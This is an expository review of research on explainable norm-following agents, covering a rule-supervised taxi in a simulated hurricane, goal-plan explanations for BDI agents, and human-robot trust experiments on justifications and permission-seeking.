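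The supervisor checks only the next action, so it can let an agent reach a situation where it has to break a rule. Neufeld imagines a self-driving car that follows a one-way street to a private road, where it may not enter the private road or reverse. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) makes the same criticism. In experiments with the video game Pac-Man, supervised agents with a rule against eating ghosts still ate a few, but only when no available action complied with the norms.

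Neufeld and van Berkel built their Normative Narrator by adding explanations to a supervisor of this kind. They demonstrate it on a taxi in a simulated maze, where rain can develop into a hurricane. These are the taxi's norms:

| Norm | Kind | Value it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| A hurricane counts as an emergency | constitutive | none |
| Being at the shelter counts as being safe | constitutive | none |
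| Being at home counts as being safe if there is no flood risk | constitutive | none |
| With a passenger on board, be at the destination | obligation | Duty |
| If you are failing to be at the destination, head toward it | contrary-to-duty obligation | Duty |
| In an emergency, be at a safe place | obligation | Safety |
| If you are failing to be at a safe place, head toward one | contrary-to-duty obligation | Safety |
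| In an emergency, you may be away from the destination | permission | none |

The taxi breaks its duty to be at the destination as soon as it picks up a passenger, because it can't get there instantly. Linear temporal logic (LTL) handles this better, because a taxi still on its way has not broken the formula F atDestination, which means "eventually at the destination". The narrator's logic evaluates one moment at a time, so it needs a pair of norms in place of "eventually".

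### How the taxi chooses

The narrator uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver computes the sets of conclusions they support, called answer sets. Rules can hold by default, so an exception can override them. A solver called deolingo adds obligations and prohibitions, and a companion program, xclingo, records which rules led to each conclusion. The narrator then narrows down the taxi's options at each step:

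1. For each available action, it lists the facts that would be true if the taxi took it, such as "heading toward safety".
2. deolingo applies the norms to those facts and produces an answer set for the action.
3. The narrator counts the violations in each answer set. A violation is an obligation that the taxi doesn't fulfil or a prohibition that it breaks.
4. It keeps the actions with the fewest violations.
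5. If more than one action is left and they all break at least one norm, it compares the values behind those norms.
6. The taxi chooses among the remaining actions by its learned estimates of reward.

The narrator can also work during training, by letting the taxi take any action but penalizing those that the count would have excluded. The narrator can still explain which norms an action breaks, but the taxi chooses its actions based on what it has learned.

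### West instead of east

A passenger asks the taxi to go east to a hotel, but because of a hurricane the taxi goes west toward the shelter. When the passenger demands an explanation, the narrator answers in two tiers. Neufeld and van Berkel take this idea from Ralph Johnson's theory of argument. The *illative* tier gives the reasons for and against each action. The *dialective* tier shows why the reasons for the alternatives were not good enough.

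The illative tier lists the brute facts, institutional facts, obligations and number of violations for each action. For west, these include the brute fact that the taxi is heading toward safety, the institutional fact that there is an emergency, and the obligation to be at a safe place. West has three violations, and so does east:

| Obligation | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Be at a safe place | broken | broken |
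| Head toward a safe place | broken | kept |
| Be at the destination | broken | broken |
| Head toward the destination | kept | broken |
| Violations | 3 | 3 |

The dialective tier begins with a trace of the rules that applied, working backwards from each obligation to the facts that triggered it. The taxi had to head toward safety because it was not yet at a safe place. It had to be at a safe place because the hurricane counted as an emergency. The obligation to head toward the hotel, which the taxi broke, traces back in a similar way to the passenger on board.

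The narrator then compares the values. East and north promote Duty but oppose Safety, while west promotes Safety but opposes Duty. Safety ranks above Duty, so the narrator recommends west. West is the only action left, so the taxi's learned preferences played no part and the explanation covers the whole decision.

The sample code in the paper does not quite produce this result. It treats an action as opposing Safety if it violates the obligation to *be* at a safe place. West violates that obligation too, because the taxi has not reached the shelter yet. To produce the published result, the program has to check the obligation to *head toward* safety instead.

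### An exception or a sacrifice?

In a footnote, Neufeld and van Berkel explain that they dropped the permission from the taxi's norms for this example to create a conflict. With the permission in place, the hurricane suspends the duty to be at the destination. The duty to head there then never arises, because it depends on breaking the first duty. Going east would involve two violations and going west only one, so the taxi would go west without comparing any values.

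The behaviour would be the same, but the passenger would get a different answer. With the permission, the taxi had no duty to go to the hotel during the hurricane, whereas without it, the taxi had that duty and broke it for safety.

Van Berkel and Straßer argue for contrastive explanations because people affected by norms need to know why an obligation applies to them, especially when another one seems to conflict with it. Someone may ask why they are allowed to overtake on the left when they have a duty to drive on the right. A good answer cites the permission and explains that overtaking is an exception to the duty. They therefore use questions of the form "Why φ, despite ψ?", where ψ is a competing obligation. In the shopping robot's "why" questions, the foil is instead something else the robot could have done. The taxi's passenger is asking both why the taxi went west rather than east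 and why it did so despite its duty.

They also list types of conflict that an explanation should distinguish. A parking ban that exempts medical staff contains an exception. "Don't be late, but if you are, not by more than ten minutes" contains a contrary-to-duty obligation, and a person who arrives five minutes late has still broken the first rule. *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems* develops another logical framework for questions such as "Why should I perform A rather than B?" and applies it to legal examples.

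In van Berkel and Straßer's model, the explanation is a dialogue between a robot and a human. Suppose the robot tells Billie not to say that she is coming, and she asks why, despite her duty to tell her neighbours:

1. The robot argues that Billie isn't going, and that someone who isn't going must not say she is.
2. It asks Billie to support the competing duty.
3. Billie argues that she ought to help, and that someone who helps must tell the neighbours. She also shows that this conflicts with the robot's argument.
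4. The robot replies that the duty to help cannot guide her now, because she is not going.

The explanation succeeds because Billie has no further objection that the rules support. If the robot had instead told her to announce her visit, she could have refuted it. Van Berkel and Straßer prove that the robot can defend an argument against all objections exactly when the underlying logic accepts it, provided both sides make every available argument. The robot therefore can't win by stopping before the human has raised a good objection.

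The Normative Narrator adopts the two tiers but leaves out the dialogue. In a dialogue, the passenger could ask why the taxi didn't take them home, since being at home can also count as being safe. If there was a flood risk, the taxi could cite the condition in that constitutive norm.

### Counting before values

Ranking Safety above Duty doesn't guarantee the safer choice, because the narrator counts violations first and uses values only to break ties. Suppose the taxi company adds a norm that drivers must follow their passengers' directions. In the version without the permission, west now has four violations and east still has three. The narrator removes west before comparing any values, and the taxi drives east toward the hotel in a hurricane. The shopping robot's strict priorities avoid this problem.

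The count also depends on how the designer divides up the norms. Replacing the two Duty norms with a single norm to make progress toward the destination would change the totals but not what the taxi owes its passenger. An explanation that reports "3 violations" for each action makes the options look equally bad, but the equal counts partly reflect how many rules the designer wrote.

### What the taxi gives up

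Neufeld and van Berkel trained the taxi for two million steps and measured its behaviour over 100 episodes, using the full set of norms.

| Measure | Without the narrator | With the narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Average violations of "be at a safe place" | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Average violations of "head toward a safe place" | 6.97 | 0 |
| Average violations of "be at the destination" | 2.66 | 6.24 |
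| Average violations of "head toward the destination" | 0.39 | 0 |

The taxi always heads for safety when it has to, but every step on the way breaks the obligation to be at a safe place, so the average total falls only slightly, from about 20 violations to about 14. Deliveries drop because the taxi sometimes waits at a safe place so long that the episode ends before it can pick up or drop off its passenger.

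The increase in violations of "be at the destination" is harder to explain. A taxi that shelters with a passenger on board is away from the destination for longer, but the permission should suspend that duty during a hurricane. The permission seems to have been in force, because otherwise a taxi carrying a passenger to the shelter would sometimes have violated "head toward the destination", and it never did. The extra violations therefore probably happened in calmer weather. Because the supervised taxi shelters during the hurricane, it has to make more of the journey while the duty applies than the unsupervised taxi, which does some of its driving while the duty is suspended.

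A taxi that drives through hurricanes delivers more people, but it takes risks its designers wanted to rule out, so a delivery rate of 55% is not necessarily a failure. Some of the lost deliveries may still be avoidable. Neufeld and van Berkel note that an agent can perform significantly better when it learns from punishments during training and the narrator also filters its actions afterwards, because the agent can then plan around the norms.

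### Single steps and ready-made sentences

The shopping robot compares whole trips, but the taxi's explanation compares only the options for the next move. The totals for going east and going west stay the same whether the hotel is two streets away and the shelter twenty, or the other way round. A passenger who asks why the taxi didn't stop briefly at the hotel first would get no answer, because the narrator doesn't evaluate that route.

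This becomes a bigger problem when an agent learns to plan ahead. It may break a norm now to avoid breaking several later, and comparing single actions would make that look like a mistake. Neufeld and van Berkel want future versions to compare how many violations the agent expects from different courses of action. The explanations would then be more like the shopping robot's, but they would use averages instead of a single alternative trip.

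The narrator's English is also less flexible than the shopping robot's. The designer writes a sentence next to each rule, such as "Agent must be at a safe place because of emergency", and the program prints it whenever the rule appears in the trace. Nothing checks that the sentence matches the rule. If the designer changed the rule to cover floods but forgot to update the sentence, the taxi would apply the new rule but give the old explanation. Where the program fills in a generic sentence, the result can be as awkward as "Obligation to be at toward(atSafety) was fulfilled".

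Neufeld and van Berkel call the explanations understandable but did not test them on anyone. Even the excerpt they print has sixteen lines, many nested inside others. An engineer looking for a faulty rule could use that detail, but a passenger in a hurricane would probably rather hear that the taxi is going to the shelter because their safety comes before the trip to the hotel.

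## Goal-driven agents: the coffee, pancake and rescue examples

The shopping robot and the taxi decide by comparing the rules that each option breaks. Many programmers instead build agents that pursue goals using ready-made plans. Such an agent can explain an action by what it wanted, believed and preferred. It can mention a norm only if its designer has built one into its goals and plans.

The usual design for a goal-driven agent is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are what it currently accepts as true about the world, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. The programmer writes a library of plans. Each plan has a goal, a condition that must hold before the agent can use it, and a list of steps, which are either actions or further goals. The shopping robot's planner searches through possible trips, but a BDI agent only has to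 find a plan for its goal whose condition holds, then do the same for any goals among the steps until it reaches actions.

### Reading reasons off a tree

A goal-plan tree is a diagram of an agent's goals, the alternative ways to reach each goal, and the actions each way involves. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues use a tree about getting coffee at a university. The kitchen has a machine that makes free but bad coffee and needs a staff card. Ann, a colleague, has a better machine in her office, and a shop sells very good coffee.

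- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (in this order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Take own card, if the agent has one
      - Borrow a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in: go to the office, take a pod, get the coffee
  - Shop coffee, if the agent has money: go to the shop, pay, get the coffee

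The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain their choices with three kinds of reason: desires, beliefs and valuings. A valuing is a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. The coffee agent's valuings are preferences for one available option over another. Winikoff and colleagues wrote a program that collects all three kinds of reason from the tree.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works through a case in which the agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was also available, and the agent had money for the shop, but Ann was out. If someone asks "Why did you take your own card?", the program looks in these places:

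- For desires, it takes the goals above the action in the tree. It skips "choose one" goals, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
- For beliefs, it takes the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out alternatives.
- For valuings, it takes every alternative that was available at a "choose one" goal and that the agent did not choose.

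This produces six reasons. If the person instead asks "Why your own card rather than a colleague's?", only two remain.

| Reason | Kind | When the foil is a colleague's card |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | desire | removed, because borrowing a card serves the same goal |
| I had my own card | belief | kept |
| A staff card was available | belief | removed, because it is a condition of the kitchen plan, which includes both ways of getting a card |
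| Ann was not in her office | belief | removed, because it affected the choice of coffee, not the choice of card |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | valuing | kept |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | valuing | removed, because it affected the choice of coffee, not the choice of card |

Three filters do this. The first drops any desire that lies above both the action and the foil. The second does the same for conditions on goals and plans. The third applies to the reasons for choosing between options, which are failed conditions and valuings. It keeps only those that belong to the lowest goal shared by the action and the foil, or to a goal below it, because the two courses of action separate there. Here, the lowest shared goal is "get a staff card", so the third filter drops the reasons for choosing the kitchen.

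A fourth filter removes the preconditions of earlier actions. It has no effect here because taking the card is the first action. But if the agent later had to choose between a mug and a paper cup, it would not mention the card when explaining why it chose the mug. Winikoff argues that people who ask about one action have accepted everything before it, since otherwise they would have asked about an earlier action.

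### When the foil is unstated

If the question contains no foil, Winikoff has the program work out every possible foil and combine the answers. The program removes a reason only if every foil would remove it. A foil is an action that the agent did not take and that could have been the first step of an alternative at some "choose one" goal above the action in question. When the agent takes its own card, the three foils are borrowing a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop.

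In the coffee example, this brings back all six reasons. When the foil is the shop, the lowest shared goal is "get coffee", so the filters keep everything below that goal and every reason for the choice made there. The answer includes Ann's absence and the preference for the agent's own card, though neither explains why the agent didn't go to the shop. A person therefore gets the short answer only by naming a foil close to the action.

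The definition also leaves some actions without a foil. For example, going to the kitchen is never the first step of an alternative, because the agent has to get a card first. If the method is applied literally and treats "Why did you go to the kitchen?" as a contrastive question, its answer is empty, so the agent would have to give the full explanation instead.

To measure how much the filters shorten answers, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the full and contrastive answers for every action and each of its foils. Contrastive answers can't be longer than full ones, since the filters only remove reasons. The typical contrastive answer stopped growing once full answers had more than ten reasons. Each comparison used a single stated foil, so the results don't show how long answers would be when the foil is unstated.

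### Are these the agent's real reasons?

The desires and beliefs come from the structure that the agent uses to act, so they are good evidence of why it acted. The valuings are weaker evidence, because whenever another option was available, the program reports that the agent preferred the one it took. An agent that chose between two cards at random would still claim to prefer the one it chose. In the same position, the shopping robot reports that the alternative would have been just as good.

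Designers can avoid this by recording what the agent prefers and why. In the coffee example, Winikoff and colleagues label each option with its quality, cost and distance. A visitor called Jo cares most about quality, so he would go to the shop when Ann is out and he has money. If Jo starts near the shop, he can explain that he had money, that the shop has the best coffee and that quality matters most to him. The agent with the six reasons chose the kitchen, so it must have other priorities.

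The program's English explanations can still be one-sided. In another version of the example, quality and price are equally important and distance matters less. The explanation is then that the shop is better than the alternatives in quality and distance. It omits price, one of the two most important attributes, on which the shop is the worst of the three options. The program produces a better explanation in a different case, where it includes the drawback that the kitchen's coffee is poorer "despite quality of coffee being my most important attribute".

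### How a norm gets into the tree

The coffee tree contains no norms, so the explanation "I preferred my own card" doesn't show why the agent has that preference. The university may forbid borrowing cards, or colleagues may be slow to hand theirs over.

Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, show how to represent a norm in an agent of this kind. Their example is a commuter who can walk, share a ride, drive or take public transport, where passengers must have a valid ticket or pay a fine. The designer turns this norm into a goal of its own, with three plans:

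- violate the norm, at the price of a likely fine and some loss of reputation;
- conform by buying a ticket, which costs money but supports a public service;
- do nothing, if the norm does not apply because the agent is not a paying passenger.

The designer then links this goal to the public transport plan, so that the agent has to deal with the norm before it travels. An agent that values sustainable travel compares the ticket price of 1 unit with the expected fine of 1.5, which allows for the chance of getting caught. It first multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects its attitude to paying for public services. With a factor of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5 and the agent buys one, but with a factor of 2, it counts as 2 and the agent knowingly travels without one. The norm can also lead the agent to drive instead, if driving costs less than both the adjusted ticket price and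 the expected fine. The loss of reputation has no effect, because the example's preferences compare only speed, sustainability and cost.

This agent treats a norm very differently from the shopping robot, which would not steal however many items it had to go without. A BDI agent also has trouble with bans on situations, such as being outside a shop with unpaid goods. It would have to look ahead to see which plans lead to the banned situation, and standard BDI platforms don't do that. Winikoff and colleagues suggest instead banning the action that leads to the situation, such as walking out of the shop with unpaid goods.

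Their system does not produce explanations, which they leave to future work. They give one sample sentence, in which an agent reports that it walked to avoid a fine for travelling without a ticket. It mentions the punishment, but the listener has to infer the norm. The commuter in their example would not give this answer, because walking comes last in its preferences.

Combining this system with the coffee program would not be enough to make the agent cite its norms. If someone asked why it bought a ticket, the agent would explain that it wanted to use public transport, that it was a passenger, and that it preferred buying a ticket to the plan called "violate norm". The norm would appear only in the name of that rejected plan, because the norm is a "choose one" goal and the program leaves such goals out of its answers. The designers would need to add a separate kind of reason to have the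 agent state what the norm requires.

### Which reasons do people like?

In an early survey about the coffee example, 109 people ranked five explanations. The two they generally ranked highest were one that combined beliefs with a valuing and one that compared the chosen coffee with the alternatives in concrete terms.

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked about a phone assistant called SAM. SAM has just bought its user a bus ticket home, although the user normally walks or cycles. The explanations combined up to four parts:

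| Part | SAM's reason | Effect on the odds of a higher ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing | the bus is quickest, and speed matters most to you | about 11 times higher |
| Belief | there was no bicycle, but there was money | about 2.3 times higher |
| Desire | I want to let you catch the bus | about 1.7 times higher |
| Link | you needed a ticket to go by bus | about 69% lower |

People liked the explanation that combined beliefs and valuings best. The explanation with all four parts and the one with only a valuing came next, and the two without a valuing came last. Winikoff and Sidorenko therefore advise against the single-reason answers that some earlier systems gave. They are more cautious about links. Only the longest explanation contained one, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link.

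SAM's valuing is a guess about what the *user* cares about. If the explanation includes it, a person who walks home for exercise would see that SAM had misjudged them and could correct the guess. An explanation with only the beliefs would not reveal the mistake. However, the survey measured which explanations people preferred, not whether they would notice such an error.

### Full, contrastive or no explanation

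For the 2026 paper's experiment, Winikoff recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed 104 of the 161 responses. A computer randomly assigned people to read full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. The reported averages imply that 35 people read full explanations and 34 read contrastive ones, leaving 35 who read none. The 89-person study of the shopping robot had no group without explanations.

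Every participant read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a drone that helps with search and rescue. Software selected the reasons from a goal-plan tree, but a person put them into English, so the experiment did not test automatic wording. At the end, all three groups saw both explanations for every scenario and chose between them.

| What the system did | Reasons in the full answer | What the contrastive answer kept | Which people preferred |
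|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | the ingredients were at home | contrastive |
| 2. Mixed by hand | 3 | there was no mixer | contrastive |
| 3. Flipped a pancake with a spatula | 4 | the robot had a spatula | full |
| 4. Flew towards a charging station | 4 | the drone was not at the station | full |
| 5. Gave supplies to a rescuer | 7 | the drone was there with supplies it had not yet delivered | no clear preference |
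| 6. Flew towards the depot | 7 | the drone had no supplies and was not at the depot | no clear preference |

None of these explanations includes a valuing (a preference), the part people liked most in 2023. The experiment therefore compares longer and shorter lists of goals and beliefs, and the results might be different for explanations that include valuings.

After the three scenarios for each system, people rated their trust in it on six statements, with 5 as the highest score. The table shows the median for each group.

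| System | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 (or 3.17) | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 (or 3.0) | 3.5 |

The paper reports the medians for full explanations inconsistently. They are 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.17 for the drone in the comparison with contrastive explanations, but the two values are swapped in the comparison with no explanation. Contrastive explanations did better than full explanations with either set of medians, with p-values of .009 for the pancake robot and .042 for the drone.

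Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more or less trust than no explanation. A modest effect could easily go undetected in groups of about 35, but the study doesn't support the common assumption that an agent gains trust by explaining itself.

In scenarios 1 and 2, the contrastive group was more confident than the full group that the system had done what it should. In scenarios 3 and 4, people who had read no explanation were more confident of this than those who had read the full one. The contrastive group felt that it understood the system better only in scenario 2. The two groups with explanations did not differ significantly in their ratings of the explanation's quality or level of detail in any scenario.

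### How strong is the result?

The experiment involved many tests, so some would probably give a p-value below .05 by chance. The comparison of full and contrastive explanations used two tests of trust, six of perceived understanding and six of perceived correctness. With a standard correction for all 14, none of the differences is significant. If the correction covers only the two trust tests, both remain significant under the Holm method, which Winikoff used when comparing explanations with giving no explanation. The preferences in scenarios 1 to 4 are much stronger evidence, with p-values between .004 and .000009.

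The exclusions are a more serious concern, because they removed more than a third of the responses. Thirty people failed one or both attention checks, which asked whether they agreed with absurd statements, such as "autonomous systems should be made of cheese". Winikoff then removed another 27 people whose answers to the short and long trust questions were too far apart.

Excluding people for failing attention checks is routine. The second exclusion is riskier because it depends on trust, the outcome the experiment was meant to measure. People answered the short question after each scenario and the long questionnaire after the third, so someone whose trust changed along the way could look inconsistent. If one kind of explanation changed people's minds more often, the exclusion would have removed more of the people who read it and could have biased the comparison. Repeating the analysis with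 these 27 people included would show whether the result depends on excluding them.

The foils were also a problem because a contrastive explanation is supposed to answer the question a person has in mind, and the people in this experiment never asked one. In scenario 3, the foil was to toss the pancake instead of using the spatula, so the answer mentions the spatula but not that the first side was ready, which someone wondering "why now?" would want to know. Winikoff suggests this mismatch as a reason people preferred the full version.

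In Scenario 4, the drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station. The obvious question is why it isn't guiding the rescuer. The contrastive answer uses an even stranger foil and explains why the drone isn't *already charging*: it hasn't reached the station. The filter has removed the low battery from the explanation, though that was the one reason people needed. People preferred full explanations most strongly in this scenario.

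Some of the full explanations had faults. In scenarios 5 and 6, the drone is delivering supplies, but the full answers mention a task to *guide* the rescuer. In scenario 4, the full answer includes "I have not received any new requests", which could sound as if the drone has forgotten the request it accepted. These lines do not appear in the contrastive answers, so they may have contributed to the drone's lower trust score among people who read full explanations. Winikoff suggests that explanations reduce trust when they are too long or complex. Both could be true, and repeating the experiment with corrected wording would help to separate the two effects.

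Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil. This would prevent the mismatches in scenarios 3 and 4, but users can name a foil only if they know which alternative they expected.

### Finding the disagreement through dialogue

A conversation can help when a person knows only that the agent did something unexpected. Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, assume that the person and the agent each have their own version of the agent's plans and of what happened at each step. The person and the agent take turns revealing parts of their versions until they find a difference.

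In one example, a rover has to drive to a waypoint, continue to a second location and drill for a sample. It stops at the waypoint. The conversation goes roughly as follows:

1. The person asks why the rover did not make its second move.
2. The rover asks why the person expected it to.
3. The person cites a plan for the second move. It requires the rover to be at the waypoint, to have the goal of going on, and to believe that the terrain is safe.
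4. The rover agrees about the waypoint and the goal but replies that the terrain was no longer safe from step 15.
5. The person asks why it believed that, and the rover answers that it perceived the change at step 15.

The person's expectation is the foil, and the rover learns the reasons behind it so it can focus on the one belief the person got wrong. Dennis and Oren prove that if the two sides disagree about which action occurred, some dialogue will trace the disagreement to its source. The source may be a plan that only one of them knows, a difference in the priority they give to plans, or a difference in what they think the agent perceived. Because unrestricted dialogues can contain many digressions, they also define a strategy in which each side asks "why" only about things it disputes.

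A second example involves a robot that inspects a site such as a nuclear waste store. The person thinks that inspecting the walls takes priority over inspecting the barrels, but the robot's program gives the two tasks equal priority. The dialogue ends when the person states this belief. The robot can then identify the disagreement, but the person can't, because the robot has no move for telling them about it. Dennis and Oren think such a move would be easy to add.

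The method finds mistakes about what the agent believed and how its plans work, but it does not help a person who understands both and still thinks the agent acted wrongly. That person needs something closer to van Berkel and Straßer's dialogue, in which the human can raise a competing duty.

Two programs, one playing the human, produced both sample conversations, and Dennis and Oren selected them because they made sense. Dennis and Oren assume that both sides reason without errors and forget nothing, but real people sometimes make mistakes and forget things. The conversations also contain raw program code, so a version for ordinary users would need a translator like those described earlier.

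### Explaining from the execution record

Unlike Dennis and Oren's dialogue, the coffee program does not refer to particular moments. A goal-plan tree shows what an agent *can* do, with one place for each action, which becomes a problem when the agent repeats an action. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues argue that an agent should base its explanations on a record of what it did, with a time for every belief, plan and action.

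Their example is a cleaning robot that checks one location after another. When a location is empty, the robot's plan is to move to the next one and start the same plan again, so a tree of its plans would never end. The robot also picks up garbage many times, possibly for different reasons, so the person has to ask about a particular occasion, such as "Why did you pick up the garbage at step 2?"

The paper prints eight entries from the program's answer. In plain English, they mean that the robot found no garbage at step 1 and kept checking, then found some at step 2 and picked it up to carry it away. Five of the entries are nested goals or plans. Two others give the same fact in different forms, that there was garbage at step 2 and that the plan for an empty location did not apply then. A person would need only one of these, so the answer is accurate but still needs editing.

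A record like this could also store the old rules that the shopping robot needs when its owner changes its rules after a trip. But the record contains only what the agent reports, and the program leaves out an action's conditions or effects if nobody has described them. Winikoff and colleagues prefer an incomplete answer to a false one.

The researchers translated the cleaning robot's record by hand for the demonstration, although they have built most of the software for collecting it automatically. They have not tested the explanations on users.

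The approach also avoids the invented preferences in the coffee method. Jason, the programming language it uses, checks the available plans in the order the programmer wrote them and picks the first whose condition holds, without comparing it to later plans that would also work. The program therefore reports a valuing only when it has separate evidence of a preference. This prevents a false answer, but the program can't explain why the agent chose the first plan over the second, because it has no way to express that the first came earlier in the code.

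## Robots that justify breaking a norm

The taxi in the hurricane broke its duty to its passenger, and defended this by ranking Safety above Duty. A passenger with a flight to catch might rank Duty higher. Several experiments have tested whether naming the norm it upheld helps a robot when the listener may think it chose wrongly.

### Justifications against mere explanations

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, on robots that can obey one norm only by breaking another. Whatever such a robot does, someone will disapprove. The experiments compared justifications, which name the norm or value that an action upheld, with explanations that give only the robot's reason for acting. Justifications did more to reduce people's moral disapproval and restore the robot's apparent trustworthiness,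 even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice.

*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) summarises Malle and Phillips's work on this comparison. A robot is told to act in a moral dilemma, where either acting or doing nothing may violate a norm. The explanations that failed to protect the robot from blame correctly stated the cause of its decision but left out the norms.

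For the taxi, a causal explanation might be "I turned west because the shelter is to the west", and a justification might be "I turned west because your safety matters more than finishing the trip".

The advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, especially since the later experiments replicated it and extended it to other cases. But experiments with thousands of people can detect small differences, so the result doesn't mean that a justification wins back most of the trust a robot has lost.

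### Blaming the act and trusting the robot

The three experiments led to the conclusion that people blame the robot for breaking a particular norm while also giving it credit for a general ability to make trustworthy decisions. These judgments are compatible because blame is about one action, while trust is about what the robot will do next.

People treat each other the same way. If a colleague misses your talk to sit with a sick neighbour, you may think she should have come and still rely on her next week. Her reason shows that she knew she owed you something, and that it took a serious matter to keep her away. The taxi's justification gives its passenger similar evidence. If the taxi mentions only the position of the shelter, the passenger can't tell whether it recognises any duty to them.

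A designer can't avoid the problem by having the robot do whatever people would approve of in a human, because people can judge robots differently. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people. Participants expected a robot, more strongly than a human, to sacrifice one person to save many, and they blamed it more than a human when it did not.

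### When naming a priority is not enough

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) studied a human or robot partner whose route led into a hazard. Afterwards the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation repaired people's view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, but the second repaired only their view of its ability. Whether the partner was a human or a robot made no difference.

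The second account names a priority, so by the looser definitions it is a justification. It may have failed because that priority was speed. People who have just faced a danger are unlikely to feel that speed was worth the risk to them, whereas someone observing a dilemma can usually see some merit in both norms. Kox and colleagues did not test this difference, so it remains a guess.

The result also shows why a single trust score can mislead. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a finding from earlier work that people decide whether to hand a robot a task by judging its ability and its intentions, not by overall trust alone. Someone who hears the partner's second account could think that the partner drives well but doesn't care about them.

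*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (2021) found that a robot's reasons hardly affected how people judged it. The robot did something morally ambiguous and explained it as a way to advance itself, help others, do what is good, do what is logical or do what is normal. The choice of reason made no significant difference to the judgments of people who watched the robot on video. People who were in the room with it held it less responsible for behaviour related to liberty or oppression if it appealed to what is normal, but they did not trust it more. Plenty of normal conduct is wrong, so calling an act good comes closer to justifying it than calling it normal, but the appeal to what is good did no better.

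According to *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023), a review by Esterwood and Robert found no consistent pattern in what repairs trust between people and robots.

### A robot that crosses the line

Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, put 20 people in a room with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. Each person sat at a table inside an area marked with red tape, about a metre away, and was told that no robot should cross the tape. While they worked on a dot-to-dot puzzle, Pepper approached to "scan" their paper, which required coming within half a metre of them. A researcher controlled the robot from the side.

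Everyone went through four versions of the encounter, in one of four orders.

| | Pepper asks first | Pepper crosses without asking |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | "Can I proceed and cross the comfort line?" | does not mention the line |
| Explanation | says that it needs information for its next task and must come closer, then asks the same question | says, once across, that it needed information for its next task and so had to come closer |

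After each version, people rated six statements, and Welzel and colleagues averaged the ratings into a trust score. Trust was much higher when Pepper asked (F(1,19) = 23.84, p < .001). Explanations had no significant effect on trust (F = 0.49, p = .491), whether or not Pepper had asked.

The effect of asking was probably larger than the partial eta squared of .239 given in the paper, because the F value implies about .56. The printed figure may be a related measure that also counts differences between participants.

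The paper's discussion also wrongly describes the loss of trust as especially marked when Pepper crossed without asking and without explaining. In the pairwise comparisons, trust was slightly lower when it did explain (t = 1.35, not significant). Two of the six statements used to measure trust were about understanding why the robot acted and finding its explanation helpful, so the score should, if anything, have favoured the versions with explanations.

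### Why the two results can both be right

The apparent conflict between the two studies may come from differences in sample, setting and wording. The smaller study had only 20 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect even though each of them tried every version. They also dealt with a robot half a metre from their chair, while participants in the larger experiments judged a robot's choice as observers.

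The wording of Pepper's answer matters most. Pepper cited its next task, which did not concern the person with the puzzle. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* defines a justification as an answer that names a norm or value both parties share. Pepper named none, so it gave a mere explanation, the kind of answer that did worse in that paper too. A robot that crossed the tape because the person seemed to have stopped breathing could have given a justification, but nobody in the Pepper study heard one.

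Asking for permission also differs from any explanation, because a person who says yes lifts the ban, and Pepper then breaks no rule by coming closer. The study therefore compared a robot that broke a rule with one that didn't, and found that people trusted the second more. One participant compared that robot to someone at the door asking to come in.

In the interviews, people said the explanations had also failed because Pepper gave them only after it had crossed without asking. One participant thought it should explain before crossing or not at all. Another said that the reason reduced the discomfort but did not make the behaviour acceptable. A third suggested that Pepper could stop at the tape, say what it needed and then come closer. The experiment did not test this, so it is unclear how much asking helped because it gave people a choice and how much because it warned them.

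Small changes in wording also had unintended effects. Although only the words had changed, three people found Pepper ruder or "sassier" when it crossed without asking, and some thought its tone or arm movements were different.

### Requests that are both wrong and impossible

Sometimes a robot has two good reasons to refuse. In an experiment by Hanson and colleagues, 97 people watched videos in which someone tells a small robot, Nao, to push, drop or throw a cup onto Gabbie, who is asleep. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, which makes nine possible requests. Nao estimates its chance of failing at 10% for pushing, 50% for dropping and 100% for throwing, so only throwing is impossible. Each person saw three of the requests and chose the best of four refusals to each.

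| Nao's refusal | Times chosen (of 291) |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and I would probably fail | 126 |
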